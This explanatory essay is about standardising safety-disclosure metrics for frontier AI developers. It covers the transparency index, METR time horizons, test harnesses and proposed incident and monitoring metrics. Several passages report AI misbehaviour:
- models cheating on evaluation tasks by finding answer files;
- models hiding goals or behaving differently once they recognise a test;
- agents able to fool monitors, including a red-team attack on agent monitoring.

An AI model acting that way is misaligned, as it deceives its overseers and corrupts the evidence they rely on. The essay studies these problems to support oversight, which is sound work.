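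Reporting death rates can give hospitals an incentive to turn away the sickest patients. Imagine a hospital that operates on 100 people, of whom 80 have a 1% chance of dying and 20 are much sicker and have a 15% chance. It can expect 3.8 deaths. If it turns away 15 of the sicker group, it can expect about 1.6 deaths among the remaining 85. Its expected death rate falls from 3.8% to 1.8% even though its surgeons are no better, and 15 very ill people have to look for treatment elsewhere.

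The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which reduced this incentive. But a surgeon examining a patient can notice things the formula leaves out. An AI developer would similarly know more than a regulator. If a law measured how often models misbehaved during "internal deployment", the developer could classify its riskiest work as "research" and improve its figure without making anything safer.

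### Why the better cases worked

In the mine, carbon and restaurant cases, someone outside the firm produced or checked the data. Government inspectors visited the mines, accredited verifiers checked the plants, and Los Angeles inspected restaurants about 75,000 times in 2003. Employers calculate their own pay gaps, but they use a set formula and payroll records that they also need for tax.

Downar and colleagues cite Hombach and Sellhorn's list of conditions under which reporting is likely to change conduct. The standard must be precise and enforceable by the state. The report must make something easier to see, and people who matter to the firm must care about it. Managers must be able to improve the result and want to do so.

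AI developers meet some of these conditions. Customers, employees and governments care about dangerous models. But nobody inspects developers as often as inspectors visit coal mines, and managers may not know how to improve. A restaurant owner can raise a hygiene score by fixing the fridge, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will behave the same way when it is not being tested.

These studies also don't show exactly how much standardisation adds. They mostly compare firms that had to publish a number with firms that didn't, or with the same firms when the number was harder to find. None compares a prescribed metric with a similar one that each firm defined for itself. The studies are good evidence that publishing numbers can change conduct, but the claim that everyone should calculate them in the same way relies more on theory. The carbon rule, which left companies some choice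 of method, is mild evidence that partial standardisation can be enough.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing AI has to a common scale for disclosure. Researchers led from Stanford University have published it since 2023. It scores developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the developer discloses a particular fact, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model.

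In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, 10 developers scored an average of 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 for 14 developers in May 2024, then fell to about 40 for 13 developers in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Scores from the three editions are not directly comparable, so their rise and fall don't show that the typical developer became much more open and then almost as secretive as before. The first two editions used the same indicators, but the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023 and asked developers to submit reports in 2024. Some developers disclosed new information in response, so at least part of the rise was real. The 2025 edition scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It also changed many of the questions, adding indicators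 on how developers acquire data and how people use their models, so a developer that published the same facts in 2024 and 2025 could have lost points.

The researchers believe that transparency declined, and they may be right. A fairer test would use only the questions that stayed the same and the companies that appeared in both editions. That test would be less up to date, since the researchers had good reasons to change their questions. A regulator that prescribed an AI metric would face the same problem, because every improvement to the metric would make it harder to compare this year's figure with last year's.

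The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer that openly describes poor safeguards can score higher than one that keeps excellent safeguards secret. The intended benefit of a disclosure is also not always clear. Shen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the index, raise this concern about its ten indicators on training data. For example, a developer can disclose the size of a dataset without helping anyone find out whether it contains their medical records.

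### The definitions inside a number

Somebody has to decide what a metric counts, even if a number looks more objective than a word such as "adequate". METR's time horizon, for example, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

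As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person a week. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30, and cheats on the other 30, for instance by finding the file with the answers.

| How the tester treats the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate | Is the time horizon at least a week? |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | No |
| Leaves them out | 57% | Yes |
| As successes | 70% | Yes |

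None of these choices is obviously right. If a model copied the answer, evaluators can't tell from that attempt whether it could have done the work. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's three figures. METR did not consider any of the June figures robust, partly because its tests contain too few very long tasks. For someone worried about safety, the number of attempts in which the model cheated may be more useful than any of the three figures.

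A model's test score also depends on its harness, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its chosen actions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test the foundation runs using unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that let it use features OpenAI had designed to help its models keep track of long tasks.

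Both scores are correct, but they have different uses. The standard harness is the same for every developer, so the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with a rival. The 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. A regulator assessing how dangerous a model could be should give more weight to the second kind of result, because an attacker isn't limited to the standard harness.

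A law could standardise how developers report a score without picking a single correct version. It could require them to name the test and the harness, state how many attempts each model had, and give the result under each way of counting cheating. This would add a few lines to a report, and readers could at least see when two developers had used the same word for different measurements.

### Four quantities that a law could prescribe now

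Some safety metrics don't depend on test scores. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contributed would see the others' reports, which would give each a reason to take part. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests more specific questions about the models that developers use in their own work. Developers could put the answers in the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 already requires.

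The table shows four quantities that a law could start with.

| Quantity | What the law would have to define | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | What counts as one incident, and the amount of use to compare it with | Combine several incidents into one, or look for fewer |
| Time from detection to report | When detection happens | Put off confirming what happened |
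| Hours of outside testing | Who counts as an outsider, and what access they need | Buy many hours of shallow testing |
| Share of internal use that is monitored | What counts as use and as monitoring | Leave out risky uses, or run a weak monitor |

A raw count of incidents would make developers that use their models a lot look worse. Suppose one developer has eight incidents in 4 million hours of work by its AI agents, and another has three in half a million. The second developer's rate is three times as high, at six incidents per million hours compared with two. The law would have to define what counts as an hour of agent work, or a developer could lower its rate by running thousands of agents on harmless tasks.

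A count would also make developers that search hard for problems look less safe. The mine study suggests a partial solution. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or kept them off work for at least a week, because employers may not report minor ones. For AI, a law could likewise base the count on break-ins to other organisations' computers, which the victims can often confirm. Near misses would need a separate count, and readers should not treat a high number of them as a bad sign.

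The time a developer takes to report an incident is easier to measure, since computers record when things happen. The main difficulty is deciding when to start counting. Suppose an automated alarm goes off on a Monday, an engineer reads it on Thursday, and managers confirm an incident the following Wednesday. If the company tells the regulator that Friday, it has taken 11 days, eight days or two, depending on which event counts as detection. A law could require companies to report all these dates, as well as the date the incident began. A company with poor monitoring would then have to reveal, for example, that an agent had been loose for a month before anyone noticed.

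Hours of outside testing are simple to add up, but they measure effort rather than results. Ten experts who can turn off a model's safeguards may learn more in a day than a hundred contractors typing questions into the public version for a month. The figure would be more useful if developers also reported what access the testers had and whether the testers could publish their findings. Even without those details, readers would learn something important if a developer reported zero hours, which is a good reason to start with this measure.

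The share of internal use that a developer monitors is probably the hardest of the four to define. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even if the public can use the same model. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. A company might devote 10% of its internal computing to an unreleased model that does research, 70% to a public model that also does research, and the remaining 20% to a public model that answers staff emails. Its internal deployments would make up 80% of the total by the first definition and 10% by the second.

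The reported figure also depends on the unit. Charnock and colleagues would let developers measure use in computing operations, hours of chip time or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If an unreleased model handles 20% of a company's tokens in a month but needs five times as much computing per token as its other models, it accounts for about 56% of that month's computing. A common metric would therefore need a single unit.

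Even a perfectly defined share would reveal little about how good the monitoring was, because a company could monitor 100% of its agents with a system that a clever agent could fool. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. They therefore also want developers to disclose how they have tested their safeguards. For changes to the process that trains new models, they ask what share a human expert reviews, and how. If the expert checks 900 trivial changes and skips the 100 most complicated ones, the company can still report 90%.

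### Who should see the figures?

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing some of this information. The share of computing power they use for internal research could reveal their strategy to competitors, and a sudden increase might push those competitors to move faster. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also suggest that developers update benchmark results after each major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

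Confidential reports still help a regulator, but they would lose the investor pressure that seems to have made mines safer. Mine safety officials already had the records, and companies improved when investors began to see them too. A sensible compromise would be to publish figures that reveal little sensitive information, such as the number of serious incidents and how quickly the company reported them, and to keep the details of monitoring private.

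Someone would also have to check the figures. Shen and colleagues use American food labels to illustrate an "enforcement gap" between what a rule requires firms to disclose and the means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. An outsider can buy a food product and have a laboratory test it, but nobody outside an AI company can count the alarms that its staff ignored. A regulator would therefore need access to the company's logs, and probably the power to check a few weeks chosen at random.

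### What tests cannot yet measure

A standard measure of whether a model is safe would be much more useful. This is at least partly possible for some properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or measure how biased it is. They object to using such tests to show that something is absent, because a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as one that never had the goal, and repeating the test won't tell them apart.

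Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so a law that required developers to report how often a model deceived its testers would favour models that behaved well when they noticed a test. It could even reward developers for training that made their models better at noticing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also report how well their models detect tests. That would help readers decide how much to trust a good score, though it wouldn't make the score itself more reliable.

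Researchers may eventually be able to test a model by examining its internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes, simple programs that read this activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, a model that gave a million honest answers would set off 10,000 false alarms. Independent testers also rarely have the access needed to use probes. Seth and Sankarapu don't think the science is mature enough to settle these questions alone, and recommend adding such methods to voluntary testing before requiring them by law.

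Tests of dangerous abilities also go out of date, as Cybench did. Charnock and colleagues recommend two public tests of research and programming skill, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but add that the best models may soon all score highly on both. A regulator could replace a test every year if it had the staff to find a good replacement and ran the old and new tests side by side for a while.
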